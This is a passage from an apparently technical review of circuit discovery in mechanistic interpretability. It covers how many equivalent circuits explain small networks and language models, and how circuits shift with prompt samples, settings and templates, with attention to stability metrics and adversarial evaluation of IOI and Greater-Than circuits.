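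A network that computes only XOR may have a lot of spare capacity, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small networks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. Training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. On simpler tasks, the networks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits.

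Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1. They couldn't test every circuit in the whole network, so they tested every circuit in its last layers, which have only three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid ones.

### Starting from the algorithm

One can also choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. For XOR, one algorithm computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both inputs are 1, then checks that the first is true and the second is false. Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that could represent such intermediate steps and tested each match with Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions.

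This stricter test didn't give a unique explanation either. In the main XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. As the layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

Some of these explanations differ less than the numbers suggest. In another XOR network, 4 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had perfect matches. All four combine the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Two of them are:

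(not both) and (at least one)

not (both or neither)

These are the same formula written in two ways. The ambiguity about location was more substantial, since either of two neurons in the first layer could represent "at least one".

### How different the circuits are

Méloux and colleagues don't report how much the circuits in their networks overlap, and a large number of circuits can differ only slightly from one another. For example, if a circuit works and six further connections make no difference to its output, each of the six can be included or left out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 circuits with zero error.

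The digit classifier is an extreme case, with 21 connections in its last layers and more than 117,000 in the layers before them. All 3,209 circuits can be extended to the whole network using the same earlier layers, so the extended circuits differ in at most 21 connections. The result shows that the circuit isn't unique, but not that the network contains thousands of separate mechanisms for recognising a digit.

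Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in an XOR network, but these use only six different sets of boundaries. The four readings that share a set give every neuron the same value on every input. For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the previous layer. We can read it as an OR gate or as a copy of "not both", and the two readings always agree because "not both" is 1 whenever "neither" is 1.

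The OR gate and the copy would give different outputs only if "not both" were 0 while "neither" was 1, which can't happen in a normal run. An interchange intervention can create this combination by taking the value of "not both" from a run where both inputs are 1 and inserting it into a run where both are 0. The OR gate should then output 1 and the copy 0. Interventions can therefore distinguish between readings that are indistinguishable in normal runs.

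XOR is also easy to match by chance, because it has only four possible inputs and a random table of answers gets all four right one time in 16. On a task with two possible answers and 1,000 prompts, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

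### Circuits with little overlap in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits in GPT-2. They trained masks on the edges, as in Edge Pruning, but required each circuit to work with all other edges set to zero. After finding one circuit, they trained again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

On the IOI task, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, which gives a Jaccard index (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit) of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so the overlap was very small but about twice that expected by chance.

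Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from backup components because both circuits support the task during normal operation, but their removal tests raise doubts about this. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other 30,000 or so edges interfere with the second circuit. The second circuit works when everything else is set to zero, but this doesn't show that the intact model uses it.

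Chen and colleagues also report an IOI circuit with only three edges. Three edges can link at most two components between the input and the output, but the chain that Wang and colleagues traced, from duplicate-token heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers, has at least three components. The three-edge circuit must therefore solve the task in another way. "John" occurs twice in each sentence, so a circuit could favour "Mary" by lowering each name's logit according to how often it occurs. With tens of thousands of trainable masks, a search may find such a shortcut even if the full model doesn't rely on it.

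Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The tests used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model must first identify Simba to reach the answer, "Scar". Yavuz patched the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into a run on the two-step question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here "Simba", while patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

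Changing the answer rarely required the full group. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit threshold after seeing some of the results and describes this comparison as exploratory.

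Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly added up, which may explain much of this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5 logits, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, and the 12 can be divided into three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7.5 logits, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. The separate subsets could therefore be parts of one mechanism, each large enough to overcome a small lead.

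### Rare and common words in the same task

Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. In their copying task, each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The correct continuation is the target word. They grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a fifth, mixed condition. All the words were lowercase, and the bands had the same distribution of word lengths. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sampling new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

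| Model | Edges in circuit | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

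In the largest model, circuits for different bands had a Jaccard index of only 0.366. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed almost as much, so most of the variation comes from the sampled words and the search. The circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. A difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is therefore weak evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

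To measure this transfer, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. But the reported gains match the entire difference in accuracy between the shared edges and the full circuit, so the test may have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those it shared with some of the other bands. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer, but is weaker evidence about the edges that only one band uses.

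Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred less well than those for more common words.

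Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation, citing a core of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. By themselves, the edges shared by all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. In the models above 70 million parameters, adding the rest of the core closed at least 99% of the gap between the accuracy of these shared edges and that of the full circuit.

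Interchangeable routes would explain why the stricter core does so badly. Suppose a task needs only one of two routes, and three of five circuits contain the first while the other two contain the second. The edges common to all five circuits include neither route, but those found in at least three include the first.

Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, and the rate was about the same when both words came from the same band. But the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may already contain the answer. A swap that late doesn't show how the model found the answer.

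A control experiment tested whether the method could detect two mechanisms if they existed. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start selects one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling its partner from a memorised table. In six of the models, they confirmed by ablation that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits ACDC then found for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. So the method can distinguish a mechanism that depends on attention heads from one that depends on MLP blocks, but the experiment doesn't show that it could distinguish two similar mechanisms in a pretrained model.

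Small differences may also remain between the frequency bands. Circuits were 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others, a statistically significant difference in every model. The difference disappeared when Makou and colleagues replaced the removed activations with zeros, so they attribute it to the original ablation method. But zero ablation also reduced the circuits' accuracy to near chance in the three larger models, which left little room for a difference to appear.

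### Testing components or testing edges

Whether two circuits seem different also depends on the evaluation method. Edge-level evaluation keeps clean activations only on the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps them on every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a circuit contains 2 of a head's 100 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps those 2, and source-level evaluation keeps all 100. Two circuits that use the same components but different edges can therefore become identical under source-level evaluation.

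Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges that all five conditions shared. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of these edges rose 85 percentage points, from about 12% at edge level to 97% at source level. In Pythia-70M, it rose 22 points.

The largest figure applies only to this incomplete set of edges. An ordinary ACDC circuit in Pythia-1.4B already had an edge-level accuracy of about 88%, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The result still shows that a set of edges that can't do the task can score highly when whole components are tested. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main test, with source-level scores as an upper bound. They also recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that different edges mean different mechanisms.

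### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers often write of "the IOI circuit" or "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues found this wording in several well-known papers, although none explicitly assumes uniqueness. The best argument for requiring uniqueness is that a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe how the network actually produces its answer. If two explanations attribute the same step to different neurons and both pass the test, we can't tell from the test which neurons perform that step.

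Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon, but usually because the explanations answer different questions or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues kept both fixed, so this kind of pluralism resolves only some of the apparent conflicts, such as the two ways of writing the same XOR formula.

Others ask only that an explanation predict what the network does and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They also mention a dispute over a method for finding an algorithm's variables in a network. Critics objected that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's developers replied, among other things, that people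 could still use its explanations to predict and manipulate the network. On this view, the 85 XOR circuits are equally good for predicting the output, because they agree on every input. Language-model circuits are harder to defend this way, because researchers can check them only on a sample of prompts.

Researchers can also control a model without understanding it well. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and had nearly the same effect on new questions. One could therefore use these neurons to predict and control the model's confidence. But replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the neurons have nearly the same values on every question. Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any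 particular capital. Someone who cares only about prediction could reply that a good explanation should also have predicted the result of replacing the activations.

Makou and colleagues' results suggest studying the core that interchangeable circuits share, or the whole class of them, rather than any single circuit. If circuits with different edges work equally well under every condition, which one is found may depend on the search rather than the model. Keeping only the edges that appear in most repeated runs should make the choice less arbitrary, and in their experiments it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

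But the core can also change from run to run. In Pythia-1.4B, only 57% of the edges that appeared in all five conditions did so in all three sets of runs. Chen and colleagues report that as they collected 20 IOI circuits in GPT-2, the set of edges common to all of them steadily shrank. Makou and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the model has several independent routes or whether several parts of one redundant computation are sufficient. They would need to ablate multiple circuits to find out.

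Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define equivalence without relying on shared edges. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models without knowing their algorithms, they create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether each variant's internal representations are more similar to those of the model it came from than to those of the other model. If they are about as similar to both, the two models get a score near 1.

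Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Models with the same algorithm had high scores with each other, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. On IOI, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different IOI circuits in the two families. However, Sun and Toneva need to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can create the variants, and this choice is ambiguous if a model has many valid circuits.

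Another response is to keep the goal of a unique explanation but require causal abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' sense, a stricter test than zero error. Méloux and colleagues write that the full theory requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for leaving out any component. This test could reject explanations that agree only in normal runs, such as one of the two readings of the neuron that receives "not both" and "neither".

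*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about circuits in a toy network, shows how further tests can narrow the choice of circuit. Several circuits had perfect scores in tests that patched the circuit itself. When the tests patched the rest of the network, to see how much of the behaviour depended on it, one set of nodes scored highest. But several choices of edges between these nodes still tied for the best scores.

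Méloux and colleagues had also found several explanations that passed interchange interventions perfectly, although they didn't apply every requirement of causal abstraction. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't determine which explanation to prefer either. They doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

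## 2025–2026: How circuits change with the sample, the wording and the settings

Even with unlimited data, a network may contain several circuits that work equally well. With a limited sample of prompts, the circuit that researchers find can also depend on which prompts they happened to use. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation in their 2026 paper. They divide it into three steps:

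1. For each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, calculate every edge's score, which is the effect of noising that edge.
2. Average each edge's scores over the sample. The result is an estimate of the edge's average effect over all prompts of that kind.
3. Apply a selection rule, such as a cut-off, to turn the averages into a circuit.

When the exact effects of all edges in GPT-2 small were calculated on individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

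Averaging removes most of this variation. Over 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves an uncertainty of 0.5/√1000, or about 1.6%, of the mean. But even this can change which edges near the cut-off enter the circuit. If the last edge included has an average score of 0.100 and the next one has 0.099, a slightly different sample can reverse their order. Removing disconnected edges can then enlarge the change, because a head that loses its only incoming edge also loses its outgoing edges.

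### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much the final circuit varies. The bootstrap is a standard way to imitate drawing new samples. From a set of 1,000 prompts, for example, one draws 1,000 at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some prompts occur several times and about 37% don't occur at all. The team made 100 such samples for each of three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement) and ran EAP-IG on each sample. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

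Across models and tasks, the average Jaccard index between bootstrap circuits was 0.561, and the average circuit error was 0.440. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues found more stable circuits with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They conclude that individual edges change with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording.

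However, these averages cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple, and the Llama circuits had their highest errors on agreement. The last two columns below show all three averages without agreement, using the figures in the paper's appendix.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index, as reported | Circuit error, as reported | Jaccard index without agreement | Circuit error without agreement |
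|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

On the same tasks, new datasets and paraphrased prompts give almost the same error, while the bootstrap circuits look even less stable than before. This is odd, because the bootstrap is supposed to approximate drawing new datasets of the same size. The original dataset may differ from the new ones in size, content or some other way.

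Resampling doesn't seem to explain the high errors either. In the instruction-trained Llama, the bootstrap circuits for IOI had an average error of 0.69, the same as the error of the EAP-IG circuit found on the original data. The two figures also match for agreement in that model (0.75) and for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.11). This weakens the paper's argument that high bootstrap errors show that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data.

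Many of the Llama circuits were also tiny and reproduced the model badly. Across the settings Méloux and colleagues compared, the circuits in the instruction-trained version had 3 to 33 edges. Their errors were 0.69 to 0.82 on IOI and 0.73 to 0.76 on agreement, so they disagreed with the model on most prompts. Their instability is therefore weaker evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model.

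In some cases, the choice of edges hardly affected the output. Two IOI circuits in the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, one with 7 edges and the other with 117, had the same circuit error (0.64) and the same KL divergence to two digits. If neither circuit carried much information about the clean prompt, both would produce nearly the same output as the corrupted run, which would explain the match. Running an empty circuit would test this explanation.

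The results for Greater-Than in Llama are better evidence of instability. The bootstrap circuits had errors of only about 0.21, but their average Jaccard indices were 0.42 and 0.33 in the two versions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.11 and the Jaccard index was 0.67. The Jaccard index of 1.00 for the agreement task in GPT-2 small is weak evidence of stability, because that circuit had only one edge under almost every setting.

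Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and its variants, but circuits also differed across Makou and colleagues' repeated runs of ACDC, which patches edges directly instead of estimating their effects.

### Changing only the settings

Researchers can also get different circuits from the same prompts by changing the settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings, varying how they estimated the scores, whether they took the sum or the median across prompts, and what replaced the ablated activations. For Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama, one combination gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 28-edge reference circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086.

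Some of the low Jaccard values come from differences in circuit size. Another combination gave a 16-edge circuit whose edges are all in the 28-edge reference circuit, but its Jaccard index was only 0.571 (16/28). *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one includes. For IOI circuits found with different random seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, but the median containment was 0.93.

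When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the search was far from random. But only about half of those 464 edges were in at least 10% of the circuits, and just four were in more than 80%, according to the paper's list of frequencies (its text gives seven). The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5%.

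In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The circuits they found changed with the strength of the noise.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of settings on IOI in GPT-2 small. The settings came from published code and included the search method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the score and the cut-off. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and the median Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.04.

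Differences in circuit size again explain part of the result. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, while others had up to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.002 with a 5,000-edge circuit, even if the larger one contains all its edges.

Mahale also looked at what an analyst would conclude from each circuit, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short description of its size and the layers it mainly used. The most common descriptions were a large circuit in the early layers (41% of circuits) and a small circuit in the late layers (28%). Two randomly chosen circuits got different descriptions 73% of the time.

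When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and described only their layers, the figure fell to 27%. For random circuits it was 38%, so the searches did find something in the model, but analysts would still often disagree about where the behaviour is located. The random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, had almost no effect on the descriptions. The score used to evaluate circuits had the largest effect. For this model and task, agreeing on a standard score would help more than drawing more samples, although 59% of pairs would still disagree.

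### A minimum level of stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend running at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-edge agreement circuit in GPT-2 small reaches this level.

The rule is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Two 7-edge circuits that share six edges have a Jaccard index of 6/8 = 0.75 and fail. Two circuits of equal size that differ in one edge each pass only if they have at least 10 edges. Two 1,000-edge circuits can differ in 111 edges each and still pass. The index also gives every edge the same weight, however much removing it would change the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

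*CIRCUS* (2026) runs the circuit search under many settings and sorts edges by how often they appear into a core, edges that depend on the settings, and noise. The frequencies still depend on which settings researchers include, and the experiments covered only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead addresses changes to the dataset, and aims to guarantee that the search returns the same circuit as long as those changes stay within a given limit.

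### Conductance

Wu and colleagues try to make circuits more stable by improving the edge scores. EAP-IG weights the gradients at all steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt equally, even if the activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Conductance-based EAP (CEAP) weights each gradient by the change in activation in that step.

Let a(k) be one entry of the activation after k of K steps, and g(k) the gradient of the task score with respect to it. The two scores are:

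integrated gradients = (a(K) − a(0)) · (1/K) · sum over k of g(k)

conductance = sum over k of (a(k+1) − a(k)) · g(k)

Both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. An edge's score is the sum of the values for all the entries of its activation.

Wu and colleagues construct an example in which the difference matters:

| Step | Change in activation | Gradient | Change × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
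| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The activation changes by 5/3 in total, but the output changes by only 2/3, because most of the movement happens where the gradient is zero. Conductance gives exactly 2/3. Integrated gradients gives 5/3 times the average gradient of 2/3, which is 10/9. Suppose a second component changes the output by 1 and gets a score of 1 from both methods. Integrated gradients then ranks the first component higher, although patching the second has a larger effect. (The paper gives both scores as three times as large, but this doesn't change their order.)

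Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The proof doesn't extend to components that interact.

To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They used the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, and two versions each of GPT-2 and Pythia. The Jaccard index between CEAP's circuits was at least as high as between EAP-IG's, and often higher. CEAP's circuits didn't consistently reproduce the model better than EAP-IG's, so the main improvement is in stability. Both methods used 200 steps, whereas Hanna and colleagues had used five. Each search covered a single prompt template (a sentence pattern with slots for the words that vary).

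### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues searched one template at a time because they had found that circuits differ between templates. They took 1,000 prompts from each task and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for every prompt. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied by template on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

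In one case, they swapped the circuits of two subject-verb agreement prompts. The first was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb such as "likes". The score is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit scored −0.224, which means it favoured the wrong forms.

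Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. But the corrupted version of the second prompt, "The teachers the parents", requires the opposite verb form. A circuit that carried no useful information would leave the model with the corrupted run's answer, so it would also favour the wrong form. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, scoring 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full model.

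*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which traces information flow without patching, also finds that IOI circuits form families by template. Name mover 9.9 plays the same general role whether the repeated name comes first or second at the start of the sentence, but it receives very different signals in the two cases.

People can phrase a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers them all. They also warn that changing a circuit found on a few templates may have unexpected effects on other templates. They regard the separate circuits as a weakness of current models, because a person could solve every version with one procedure.

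Separate circuits are not so surprising for agreement, though. After "The keys from the [noun]", the next verb must agree with "keys", but after "The teachers the parent", it must agree with "parent". A single circuit would have to work out which noun is the subject. Makou and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since circuits with different edges can perform the same function.

Smaller changes in wording may affect circuits less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one test, "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." Such rewording changed the circuits about as much as using a different part of the data. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for the original and reworded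 prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.749, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the data.

### Weight-sparse training as a remedy

A model with fewer connections might have to use the same circuit for all templates. Earlier researchers had found that training transformers to have most weights exactly zero made task circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues tested whether it also made circuits for different templates more alike. The models complete Python code, and the two tasks were to close a string with the matching quotation mark and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

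| Model | Quotation marks: Jaccard index between templates | Else or elif: Jaccard index between templates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) model | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights out of 110 million, because they predict text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits overlap less on the first task and about the same amount on the second. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates increases as the number of non-zero weights falls. But for the quotation-mark task, overlap with other tasks' circuits increases by a similar amount. The templates may therefore share more edges because the sparser models have fewer edges available, not because they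 have learned one general procedure.

Models that also limited how many activations could be non-zero had even lower overlap between templates, as low as 0.213 for quotation marks. But calling the circuits "different" is less accurate for all these models than for GPT-2 small on the agreement task. A Jaccard index of 0.369 means two circuits of equal size share 54% of their edges, while random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03.

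### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, and some prompts still had extreme faithfulness scores. Averaging edge scores across prompts could produce a circuit that suits some prompts better than others, but that can't fully explain the extreme scores. On one agreement prompt, faithfulness was 0.267 away from the ideal value of 1 with 31 edges, but about 80 away with a larger circuit.

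Poor faithfulness scores come mainly from prompts where the ratio has a small denominator. Wu and colleagues found that on these prompts the circuit's output was usually closer to the model's in absolute terms than on other prompts, even though the ratio was worse.

They also found that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same as before. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose the edges in a circuit raise the score by 5 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the edges left out lower it by 0.9 on both. The full model's change is then 4.1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second. The circuit misses the model's score by 0.9 on both prompts, but its faithfulness is 5/4.1 ≈ 1.22 on the first and 1/0.1 = 10 on the second.

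So an extreme ratio may come from a good circuit or a bad one. The evidence is correlations across prompts, and a researcher would still have to check the absolute difference in each case. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's average change by the model's average change, so that prompts with a weak response count for less. But calculated this way, circuit A in the earlier example had a perfect faithfulness of 1, even though it gave the same output for every prompt.

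### Stability as a property of the model

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats changes in circuits as information about the model instead of as a flaw in the method. He divides a task into subtasks, scores every edge on each one, and calls a model's circuit stable if the average rank correlation of the edge scores between subtasks is high. This comparison doesn't need a cut-off for including edges, which can turn small differences in scores into different circuits.

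Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on additions of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gave 64 subtasks. At a rank correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups. At a threshold of 0.4 they formed a single group, so they all had something in common. At the higher threshold, sums with the longer number first were in a different group from sums with the longer number second, which suggests that Gemma doesn't treat a + b and b + a alike. Its accuracy also depended on the order, at 70% for a six-digit number plus a two-digit number and 47% for the reverse.

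High stability isn't always desirable. Sun gave phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, logical expressions made up of "true", "false" and "not". Adding parentheses to these expressions doesn't change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when he added them. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should respond to them. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits with and without parentheses in these expressions, but the parentheses affected its accuracy much less.

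These results show that differences between circuits can coincide with failures to generalise, but not that the differences cause the failures. For the additions, the clean and corrupted prompts both came from the same subtask, so the corruption changed along with the numbers' lengths. Most of the roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma probably matter little to addition, but a rank correlation also counts their order, so noise in their scores can lower the correlation.

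In a third experiment, Sun asked two larger models whether statements about sports were plausible, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This task has no obvious subtasks, so he divided the questions into five random parts. Chain-of-thought prompting made the edge rankings significantly more similar across the parts. But with random parts, as Sun notes, the measure reflects how much the scores vary between samples of the same task, which Méloux and colleagues measured with the bootstrap. The higher similarity could therefore mean that chain-of-thought makes the models process the questions more uniformly, or only that it makes the edge scores less noisy.

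## 2024–2026: Circuits that miss the model's own mistakes

A circuit can be stable from sample to sample and match the model well on average, yet give a very different output from the model on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts by testing the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, ran the circuit on all one million combinations, and measured the KL divergence from the model each time. They then repeated the test with a million matched pairs, in which the corrupted prompt keeps details of the clean one, such as the place and object.

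| Task | Any pair: mean | Any pair: highest | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If a model puts all its probability on one answer, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 6,800.

When any clean prompt can be paired with any corrupted one, even the typical result is poor. For example, GPT-2 small favours "Tiffany" after "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", but the circuit favoured "them" when the corrupted prompt was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the mechanism Wang and colleagues described doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But unmatched prompts also insert more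 conflicting information, so some of the divergence comes from the ablation.

The matched pairs are a fairer test of rare failures. In all ten of the worst IOI examples the paper lists for them, the model chose the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's name. Several of these sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, and the paper suggests that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Grouping all the prompts by object gave some support to this idea, but the circuit also did badly on prompts with other objects. Among the ten worst unmatched pairs, "basketball" appears as often as "kiss".

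The Greater-Than circuit performed best. Its worst unmatched pairs combined a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted prompt that allows almost any ending. Even on those pairs, the circuit's most probable ending was the same as the model's.

### Limits on the worst case

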